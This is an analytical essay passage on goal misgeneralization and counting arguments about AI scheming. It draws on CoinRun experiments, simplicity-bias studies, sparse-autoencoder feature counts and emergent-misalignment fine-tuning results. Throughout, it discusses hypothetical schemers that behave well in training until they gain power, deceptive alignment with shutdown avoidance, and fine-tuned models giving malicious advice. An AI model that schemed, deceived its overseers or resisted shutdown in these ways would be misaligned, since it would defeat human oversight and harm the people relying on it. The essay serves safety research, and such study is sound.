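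A little variety in the training data can have a large effect, as Langosco and colleagues showed by training agents with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could fetch coins from anywhere in a level.

Langosco and colleagues also studied tasks that needed more changes to the training data. They trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped, but the agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys.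 When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Ruling out the rival goal of collecting keys would have required a different ratio of keys to chests in training, because moving the objects around would not have been enough.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small amount of variety may not be enough. In theory, a single level with the cheese away from the corner rules out the corner goal if the agent is perfectly optimal, but real training stops when the agent is nearly optimal. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and training ends with an agent whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum. An agent that always goes to the corner may still come that close if the cheese is elsewhere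 in at most 1% of levels. So 1,000 such levels out of 100,000 might not rule out the corner goal.

In CoinRun, an agent loses even less by ignoring the coin. Armstrong and colleagues' agent picked up 59% of the randomly placed coins without looking for them. If the same figure applied to an agent trained with random coins in 2% of levels, it would lose only about 0.8% of the total reward by ignoring them. The improvement Langosco and colleagues saw suggests that training can respond to a difference that small, at least in a simple game.

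Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program finds levels with the cheese far from the corner, and these become common in training even if they were rare before. They prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its average reward is within the same amount of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments with small grid worlds, agents trained on levels drawn from a fixed distribution pursued the wrong goal. Agents trained with current regret-based methods did so less often, but these methods didn't always find the low-regret behaviour that the theorem requires.

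The guarantee covers only levels the second program can generate, and it requires a reward that is correct on all of them. It doesn't apply to Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown choice unless developers can reproduce that choice in training. Where the guarantee applies, it bounds how much reward the agent will lose, but all goals that lead to equally good behaviour on those levels remain in the set.

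An agent can also generalise correctly while many rival goals remain compatible with its training. One agent was trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level. The rule "fetch the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end" fitted all its training data, as did similar rules for every other part of the level. Yet the agent fetched coins from all parts of the level, which would have been very unlikely if training had picked one of these rules at random.

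## Does the number of surviving goals matter, or only their probability?

The number of goals that fit an agent's training doesn't determine how likely training is to produce any one of them. Krakovna and Kramar could turn their count into a probability only by assuming that training picks uniformly at random from the compatible goals. Similarly, some people who expect AI systems to scheme argue that training is likely to produce a schemer because many goals could lead to scheming. Their critics reply that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions about neural networks in general.

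### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith compares schemers with other systems that would earn high reward. If developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to behave well until it has more power. By this count, most systems that could earn high reward are schemers. The strict counting argument is that, other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

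Carlsmith finds what he calls the hazy counting argument more persuasive, though he describes it as unprincipled and informal. The argument is that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The number of goals makes scheming harder to dismiss, but it doesn't determine how probable scheming is.

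Carlsmith hesitates over the strict version because training may favour one class of systems as a whole. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith also imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the set of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and training a trillion-parameter network might take more than a million. But the steps help only if they favour non-schemers. If both kinds of system earn the same reward, the reward can't separate them, as with the two CoinRun goals.

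### A parallel argument about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 AI Optimists essay by Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope, applies the same reasoning to overfitting. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. More networks overfit than do well on new examples, because an overfitting network can do almost anything outside its training data, while a network that does well on new examples must compute a fairly specific function. By the logic of the strict argument, training should therefore produce a network that overfits.

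Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to answers is

19,999^(10^8).

Each answer takes about 14.3 bits to specify, so a whole function takes 1.43 billion bits. The network trains on 992 problems, whose answers supply about 14,000 bits, or one hundred-thousandth of the total. If training picked uniformly from the functions that remain, the network would typically get only about 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right. When Caballero and colleagues ran the experiment in 2022, trained networks generalised to new problems. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks can compute more functions and so, by the counting argument, should overfit more, but that they usually generalise better.

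Networks can compute at least some of the bad functions. A trillion-parameter network has room for any of these tables of answers more than 11,000 times over, so it doesn't lack the storage. Tom Goldstein and colleagues also deliberately trained networks to generalise badly, by rewarding them for getting the training examples right and a second set of examples wrong. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one experiment, ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on new data, while nearby parameter settings that fitted the training data almost perfectly scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%. So bad solutions exist even close to good ones, but ordinary training rarely ends at them.

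### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. Even for dice, it fails if one divides the possibilities differently. Treating every orientation of a die in space as equally likely would imply that dice often come to rest on a corner. The same problem arises with goals, since "something other than the coin" can count as one possibility or as many.

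Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference by limiting it. Michael Huemer would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope reply that this wouldn't help, because in their view a network's goal summarises its behaviour and doesn't explain it. Their reply assumes that networks have no separate component that holds a goal.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument can't justify such a low number by itself, since it only removes a reason for a higher one. They do sketch some evidence that scheming is unlikely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. But their essay leaves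 the details for later and doesn't calculate how much this tendency lowers the probability.

### Replies to the addition example

Carlsmith grants that a hazy counting argument would have led people to expect overfitting before anyone had run the experiments, and he thinks that expectation would have been reasonable. In his example, Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week, we know that counting cinemas was a poor way to predict his leisure, but we still know little about where he eats. Similarly, the absence of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also makes it avoid scheming.

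This reply seems right, because schemers don't overfit. A schemer does well on new examples of the kind it saw in training, since doing well there is part of its plan. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin didn't overfit either. So the fact that networks solve new addition problems is weak evidence about which goal a network will have when several goals would lead to the same answers.

Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it's natural to start by giving each person a probability of about one in 1,000, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make each outcome equally likely. But goals, unlike people, have no natural units to count. "Wants paperclips" can be split into wanting them soon, wanting them forever, wanting only steel ones and so on, which breaks one of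 Keynes's conditions for assigning equal probabilities.

Others who replied, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, say that the essay's targets meant to count parameter settings or weigh goals by complexity, not to count every function equally. These two methods give similar results. Suppose a network's file has 100 bits. If a function depends on only 20 of them, the other 80 can take any values, so 2^80 settings compute it. A function that depends on 50 bits has only 2^50 settings. If every setting is equally likely, the simpler function is about a billion times as probable.

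With these weights, the argument no longer predicts overfitting, because a rule for addition takes far fewer bits to describe than a table of 100 million unrelated answers. One commenter on the essay asked what counting adds once the goals have weights. The number still matters because the total probability of the rivals is their number multiplied by their average probability. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, every rival takes 30, and each extra bit halves the probability, as under the universal prior. Each rival is then 1,024 times less probable than the intended goal. A hundred rivals together are about a tenth as probable as the intended goal, but a million are nearly a thousand times as probable.

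The strict argument therefore fails if it counts goals or functions without weights. The addition example need not refute the weighted argument, but that argument needs weights that somebody has measured or derived. One defender in the same discussion claims, without calculating the weights, that unwanted generalisations vastly outweigh wanted ones under any reasonable weighting. A critic, who hasn't calculated them either, answers that models often generalise as developers hope. For instance, assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages.

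### Sampling weights at random

One way to assign probabilities to functions is to choose a network's weights at random many times and record which function each choice produces. A function's probability is the share of choices that produce it. This method doesn't require deciding beforehand which functions are simple.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. It has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew up to 10^10 random sets of weights and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to

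P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r).

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with about 3 × 10^-39 if all functions were equally likely. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that this bias towards simple functions is the main reason networks generalise.

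Training doesn't choose weights at random, however, so the next step was to compare it with random sampling. This would mean drawing random networks and discarding any that get a training example wrong. If a function that fits the data has a probability of 10^-6 before the discarding, and all the functions that fit the data have a total probability of 10^-5, that function accounts for 10% of the networks that are left.

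In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared these shares with the results of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. For each comparison, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. Random sampling would have taken too long, so they estimated the shares with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The data included images of handwritten digits and clothes, and film reviews. The two sets of probabilities agreed well, even though those from random sampling varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They concluded that training behaves roughly like random sampling, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the number of examples per step.

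To make the counting possible, the experiment classed two networks as having the same function if they gave the same yes-or-no labels to a fixed set of test examples. It therefore can't distinguish networks that differ only on other inputs. If the test examples had been CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, an agent whose goal was to get the coin and one whose goal was to reach the end could have counted as the same function.

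### Where training departs from random sampling

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how closely randomly drawn networks that fit the training data match trained ones. With up to 32 training examples, the random networks did worse on new examples. Another group used much more data and found that typical networks that fit it did about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method changes a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracy combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches rare ones.

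The table gives results for the basic network on handwritten digits. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that get every training example right.

| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all examples at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's lead shrank from 27 percentage points to 7. The pattern was similar in most of the other networks and on images of clothes, though a lead of 5 to 14 points remained at 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use random sampling to predict goals, because even an enormous training set often contains little data that distinguish one goal from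 another.

The network's width and depth also matter. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simplified substitute for a full network. They proved that randomly drawn solutions generalise worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. They believe the width result is the first proof that random drawing can do worse than gradient descent.

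Random sampling also doesn't account for the path that training takes. Gradient descent starts from one setting and moves in small steps, so what the network learns early affects what it learns later. Suppose that 99% of the weight settings that fit the data produce a network that pursues the coin, and 1% produce one that pursues the end of the level. Random sampling would give the second goal a probability of 1%. But if moving right, toward the end of the level, is easier to learn first and already earns full reward, training might stop there on 80% of runs. The probability that training produces a goal depends on the share of starting points that lead to it, which can be very different from the share of settings that have it.

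For a language model, the path includes all the earlier stages of training. Reinforcement learning starts from a network that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so random weights may be a poor guide to what it will do. Scheming might make the path matter even more. Carlsmith discusses Katja Grace's objection that once a system behaves well to protect its long-term goal, any other long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour. The reward would then not favour one long-term goal over another, so the goal could drift. The goal the system ended up with might depend on when it began to scheme and on what else training changed afterwards.

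### The volume around a trained network

Researchers can't sample large networks at random until one of them happens to work, but they can start from a trained network and estimate how much room there is around it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, changed a network's weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before its predictions changed noticeably. From these distances they estimated the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the surrounding region. (Belrose is also a co-author of the essay on counting arguments.)

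For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate was one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). As a description length, that is about 1.2 billion bits, more than twice the size of the model's file at 16 bits per parameter. The method usually underestimates the volume, because most random directions miss the few in which the weights can change a lot. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by favouring flatter directions, but they say it's unclear how close they got to the true value.

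Comparing the volumes of two networks may be more informative than either volume alone. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with the poisoning method. The poisoned classifier had the smaller volume at the end of training, even when they measured it on ordinary training images where the two classifiers behaved alike. This supports the idea that random weights are more likely to produce networks that generalise well. They hope that similar measurements could one day detect scheming, but their experiments tested for bad generalisation and didn't involve hidden goals. They also think real training probably doesn't sample networks exactly in proportion to volume and fit. One reason is that gradient descent settles faster in directions where the error rises steeply, so it doesn't treat all the settings in a region equally.

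Singular learning theory, which Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, studies how the volume of weight settings that fit the data well shrinks as the allowed error shrinks. Let V(c) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose error is within c of that minimum. For small c, V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If a network has two weights and the error is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to c, so λ is 1. If the error is just w₁², the second weight doesn't affect it, so the settings form a strip of width 2√c and λ is 1/2. Making c 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100-fold but the strip's only tenfold. A lower λ means that more settings do almost equally well, and researchers use λ to measure a network's complexity. But λ doesn't measure what a network is trying to achieve, and networks with different goals could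 have the same λ.

### Effective size

If a few goals have nearly all the probability, a developer may be able to ignore the rest, however many there are. The effective size of a set of goals is the number of goals in the smallest subset that has nearly all the probability, say 99%. An infinite set can have a small effective size. Suppose an agent might lose interest in coins after collecting one, two, three or any larger number of them, and count each number as a separate goal. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven goals have a total probability of 127/128, or about 99.2%, so the effective size is seven.

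The result depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. In a second infinite list, the nth goal has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Both lists start with one half, but reaching the same total takes very different numbers of goals.

| Share of the probability to cover | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 goals | 99 goals |
| 99.9% | 10 goals | 999 goals |
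| 99.9999% | 20 goals | 999,999 goals |

Listing goals that cover 99% of the probability may not be enough to identify the intended goal by elimination. If the intended goal has a prior probability of 0.001 and the omitted goals have a combined probability of 0.01, then excluding every listed rival raises the intended goal's probability to only 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. To raise it to 99%, the omitted goals must have a combined probability of no more than about one in 100,000. That would take 17 goals from the first list or about 99,000 from the second.

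The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled has a very large effective size despite its strong bias toward simple functions. If their formula holds for all 2^128 functions, each tenfold increase in the number of functions covered adds only about 2.6% of the total probability. Covering half of the probability takes about 1.4 × 10^19 functions, and covering 99% takes about 1.4 × 10^38, which is 40% of all the functions. The effective size is therefore about 2^126.7. This is a long extrapolation from 10^10 samples, and training data would rule out many of the functions. Still, the calculation shows that simple functions can each be vastly more probable than complex ones without together having most of the probability.

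### From probable functions to probable goals

Even a perfect list of probabilities for functions wouldn't give the effective size of a goal space. The probability of a goal g is

P(g) = Σ P(f) × P(g | f),

where the sum runs over all functions f, and P(g | f) is the probability that a network with function f has goal g. Random sampling can at best supply the first factor.

The second factor can change the result in either direction. If 1,000 functions are equally probable, and all of them fetch the coin but jump at different moments, the effective size is 990 for functions and one for goals. Even if a single function has 99% of the probability, the effective size for goals could be large, because many goals can fit the same behaviour. To work out the effective size for goals, someone would have to decide when two goals count as the same and find a way to tell which goal a network has.

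The first factor is also harder to obtain than the sampling experiments suggest. It would have to come from the actual training process, including its starting point and the order of its stages. It would also have to cover behaviour on rare inputs where the rival goals differ, such as a chance to avoid shutdown. A developer would also need an upper limit on the total probability of everything outside the list.

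Repeated training could in principle supply that limit. Suppose a developer lists five goals in advance, trains 1,000 networks independently by the same process, and finds that every network has one of the five. If all other goals had a combined probability above 0.3%, the chance of seeing none of them would be less than 5%. But training 1,000 large language models would be extremely expensive, and the developer would need a reliable way to identify each model's goal.

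## How small is the set if goals are built from concepts the network already has?

A goal may account for very little of what a network stores. If a network already has a concept of honesty, it needs only a reference to that concept to have honesty as a goal. The reference can be far shorter than the concept itself, which is the best argument for a tight bound.

### A model in three parts

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a model into three parts: a world model, which holds what it knows; an optimisation procedure, which works out how to achieve things; and a goal. Models that do equally well on a wide range of hard tasks need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so he assumes that they differ only in their goals. In terms of description length, this amounts to

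K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimisation procedure) + K(goal | world model),

where the last term is the number of bits it takes to specify the goal to someone who already has the world model. If that term is at most k bits, there are fewer than 2^(k+1) possible goals, however large the other two terms are. Hubinger doesn't claim that real models will look like this. He uses the division because it is concrete enough to analyse.

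He also describes how training might make the last term short. Early on, a CoinRun agent might rely on a crude coin detector that makes mistakes. As the agent learns more about its environment, its world model forms a better concept of a coin. Training can then gradually replace the detector with a goal pointer, which refers to that concept instead of describing it again.

A pointer can be short and still point to the wrong thing. Hubinger uses the analogy of a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a human. For an AI system, he imagines pointers such as "whatever this human says" and "whatever Bob, the head of the company, says". Both lead to the same behaviour as long as Bob is the one giving instructions, and a limit on pointer length excludes neither.

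### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a concept takes up from the number of concepts that a large model seems to know. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 of them. That makes at most 10^10 parameters for 10,000 concepts, or about a million per concept on average. At 16 bits each, a million parameters come to 16 million bits, or about 670 pages. Honesty could take up more than this average if other concepts take up less.

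The model needs the concept of honesty whatever its goal is, if only to understand what people write. Making honesty the goal then requires only a pointer to that concept. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept a different label, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the pointer takes at most 50 parameters on average, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

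The figure of 2^50 concepts is generous. The trillion-parameter network's file has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, about one seventieth of a bit per concept, so most of the concepts would have to be combinations of a smaller set.

Carlsmith wanted to show that differences in simplicity between goals are small. If a schemer's goal takes fewer parameters than an honest model's, training might favour it, because the spare parameters can improve the model's performance elsewhere. Saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But this conclusion depends on how training favours simplicity. Under the universal prior, a goal that is 50 bits simpler than another would be about 10^15 times as probable.

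The 50 bits would limit the set to about 10^15 goals only if every goal the model could have were a pointer to one of these concepts. Carlsmith doesn't make this inference, and he doubts that we should rely on the toy model of pointers. A pointer to honesty also leaves out whose honesty matters, for how long, and what the model would give up for it.

### Counting combinations of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used sparse autoencoders to try to list the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. At each layer, a network's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite that list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers' largest dictionary had 34 million features, all from the model's middle layer. The features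 they found tended to respond to the same idea in different languages and in images.

Since 2^25 is about 33.6 million, it takes about 25 bits to pick one feature. Most goals would need several. Suppose a goal is a set of k features, each with one of 2^b strengths, from a dictionary of N features. Specifying it takes

log₂ C(N, k) + k × b

bits, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from N. For five features with eight strengths each, picking the features one after another takes 5 × 25.02 = 125.1 bits. Their order doesn't matter, and five features have 120 possible orders, which saves 6.9 bits. The strengths add 5 × 3 = 15 bits, so the total is about 133.

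| Features in the goal | Bits with 8 strengths | Bits with 65,536 strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 41 |
| 5 | 133 | 198 |
| 20 | 499 | 759 |
| 100 | 2,277 | 3,577 |
| 1,000 | 19,490 | 32,490 |
| All 34 million | 1.0 × 10^8 | 5.4 × 10^8 |

The number of bits needed to describe a goal depends most on how many features it includes. A goal with 1,000 features takes about as many bits as a page of text. Even a description that gives every feature in the dictionary its own 16-bit strength is about 30,000 times shorter than the trillion-parameter network's file.

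The size of the dictionary matters much less, because doubling it adds only one bit per feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, and picking one takes 24 bits. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that many of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary never became active, so the usable number is lower. But it also guesses from the likely width of the model's layers that about 67 million features might fit, which would take 26 bits. Even if the true number were a thousand times larger than Anthropic's dictionary, the five-feature goal would take only 183 bits.

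A list of features doesn't show how they fit together. "Deceive the user to protect the company" and "deceive the company to protect the user" contain the same ideas in different roles. Giving each of the five features its own role adds back the 6.9 bits saved by ignoring order, for a total of 140 bits. More elaborate goals, with conditions and exceptions, would take more bits.

The totals also leave out the dictionary. If each feature is a list of about 8,200 16-bit numbers, the width that the *Comments* give as a guess for Claude 3 Sonnet, then 34 million features take up about 4.5 × 10^12 bits, more than a quarter of the trillion-parameter network's file. Researchers also build the dictionary from the network's own activity rather than fixing it in advance, so the low count doesn't exclude strange goals. If a network had a very strange goal and happened to have a feature for it, picking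 out that goal would take 25 bits, like any other.

### Small changes with broad effects

If goals are pointers, a small change inside a network should sometimes redirect its behaviour on many unrelated tasks. Emergent misalignment looks like an example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on a small set of examples to write insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

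*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice in subjects such as health, law and personal finance, with about 6,000 examples for each. A model that had learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

To find what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 features that had become more active. They then steered with each one, adding a multiple of the feature to the network's activity while it ran. Ten features controlled the misalignment most strongly. Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits and picking one out of ten takes about 3, so the search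 narrowed the choice by roughly 18 bits.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports a similar effect from only one example. A direction chosen to make a model write harmful code in that example also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions.

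Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and many became broadly misaligned. Because rewards carry so little information, Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Later experiments also suggest that fine-tuning draws on concepts the models learned earlier. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four other models with single features. This raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back close to their original rates. When they searched a million web pages for the text most closely linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff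 and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

A single direction often accounts for only part of emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, copied a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own misalignment direction roughly halved its 21% misalignment rate. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* found that changing the weights of a single layer can cause emergent misalignment, but that a single steering direction reproduces it only partly. A draft analysis, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*,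 reports several independent misalignment directions with no shared core, which would mean that specifying "misalignment" takes more than one feature.

Other researchers have changed the weights with very small adapters. A rank-1 adapter changes a whole table of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. At 16 bits per number, there are at most 2^160,000 such adapters. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment.

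Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice. When they then trained the model on good advice, the misalignment mostly disappeared within 40 examples, and another round of bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also tracked the adapter's direction during training and found that sudden changes in it didn't consistently match changes in behaviour. So even when a change to the weights is tiny, it can be hard to tell what the model has learned.

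These experiments measure behavioural tendencies more than goals. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Answers that promote robbing banks and answers that express a wish to rule the world both count, though they suit very different goals. A model that gives misaligned answers 62% of the time may have no particular aim, and the figure doesn't predict whether it would resist shutdown. Two hundred harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, which suggests it was a shallow habit.

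The experiments also don't establish a bound, because they show only that some broad changes in behaviour have short descriptions. A bound would require a short description of every goal the network might have. A search that steers with one feature at a time won't find a goal that takes a thousand features to specify.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer trainable numbers than a rank-1 adapter has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which fixes a set of random matrices before training. Training then changes only the numbers that set how much of each matrix to mix into the network's weights. Many layers can share the same numbers, so there can be as few as one.

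Training just 13 numbers raised the score of a 7.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 76% to 91% on a set of maths word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a table in the same paper gives the model's starting score as 88.2%, based on another group's tests. Across six sets of maths problems, most of them harder, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

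Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, so for a given starting network and set of random matrices, this training can produce at most 2^208 (about 4 × 10^62) different networks. Unlike the 133-bit count, this limit doesn't depend on any theory of what goals are. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to bound how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems. Only the update needs a short description, so the model avoids the damage Lotfi and colleagues caused by compressing everything GPT-2 had learned.

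But a short update limits only what reinforcement learning adds, not the goals already in the starting network. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Their results cover only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. The 208-bit limit doesn't apply when a developer trains all of a model's parameters, even if a tiny update would have worked just as well.

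### Do networks have separate goals?

A goal pointer has to be somewhere in the network and affect what the network does. Belrose and Pope call this picture goal realism in their AI Optimists essay, and reject it in favour of goal reductionism, the view that a goal only summarises behaviour. If they are right, K(goal | world model) doesn't measure the length of anything inside the network.

In a later comment, Belrose calls this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative". The essay's case against counting arguments for scheming rests mainly on rejecting the principle of indifference, so it holds even if goal realism is true. The pointer argument depends on goal realism, so goal reductionism would remove the tightest bound on what a network's goals could be, along with one reason to worry about scheming.

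The steering experiments are some evidence against the strong reductionist view that a network is only a collection of unrelated habits. Steering one feature changed a model's advice on health, its political opinions and its ideas for making money all at once, so those behaviours seem to share an internal cause. But the cause may be a character that the model is imitating. A "bad boy persona" appeared in the chains of thought of some of Wang and colleagues' reasoning models. A model can imitate such a character one answer at a time without planning towards anything.

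Even if goals are spread across many habits, we can still try to count the possible goals. Suppose a network has 1,000 habits, each with one feature that triggers it (25 bits) and a five-feature aim (133 bits). Listing the habits in order of priority, to settle which wins when two conflict, takes 158,000 bits. This is about seven pages, or one hundred-millionth of the trillion-parameter network's file. The description is still short, but it allows 2^158,000 possibilities. Nobody knows whether a real network has ten habits or ten million.

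The other two parts of Hubinger's division may also vary between models. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might need extra parameters for reasoning about when to behave well, especially if its goal-directedness is "messy" and not confined to one component. Two models with the same pointer could then behave differently because they plan differently. For example, two CoinRun agents could both point to the coin, while only one considers what happens after the level ends.

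### New and missing concepts

A pointer's meaning can change even if its bits stay the same, for example when further training alters what a model understands by "harm". So far, the evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves most concepts recognisable. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, and it still picked out the important features after fine-tuning. But they fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples. Long reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks could give a model concepts that no earlier dictionary contains.

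One new concept could make the count much larger. If a goal depends on something that the existing features can't express, its description must include the new concept as well as a pointer. By Carlsmith's estimate, this could take up to a million parameters, or 16 million bits, compared with 133 bits for the five-feature goal. Most new concepts probably need far fewer bits because they build on old ones. A model that already has concepts for coins and Tuesdays can represent "coins collected on a Tuesday" with very little extra information.

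Dictionaries also miss concepts that a model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but its dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. If every concept had the same 60% chance of being in the dictionary, independently of the others, the dictionary would contain all five concepts in a five-concept goal only about 8% of the time. Boroughs are a narrow test, and a dictionary is more likely to include common ideas such as honesty. Still, a goal might depend on something rare, such as the name of a particular company or a sign that the model is under evaluation.

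Missing features affect the count only slightly, because a developer can allow for them by assuming a dictionary twice as large, which adds just five bits to a five-feature goal. They are a much bigger problem for eliminating goals, because a developer can't design a test for a goal that depends on an undiscovered feature.

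## How many tests would it take to eliminate the rivals?

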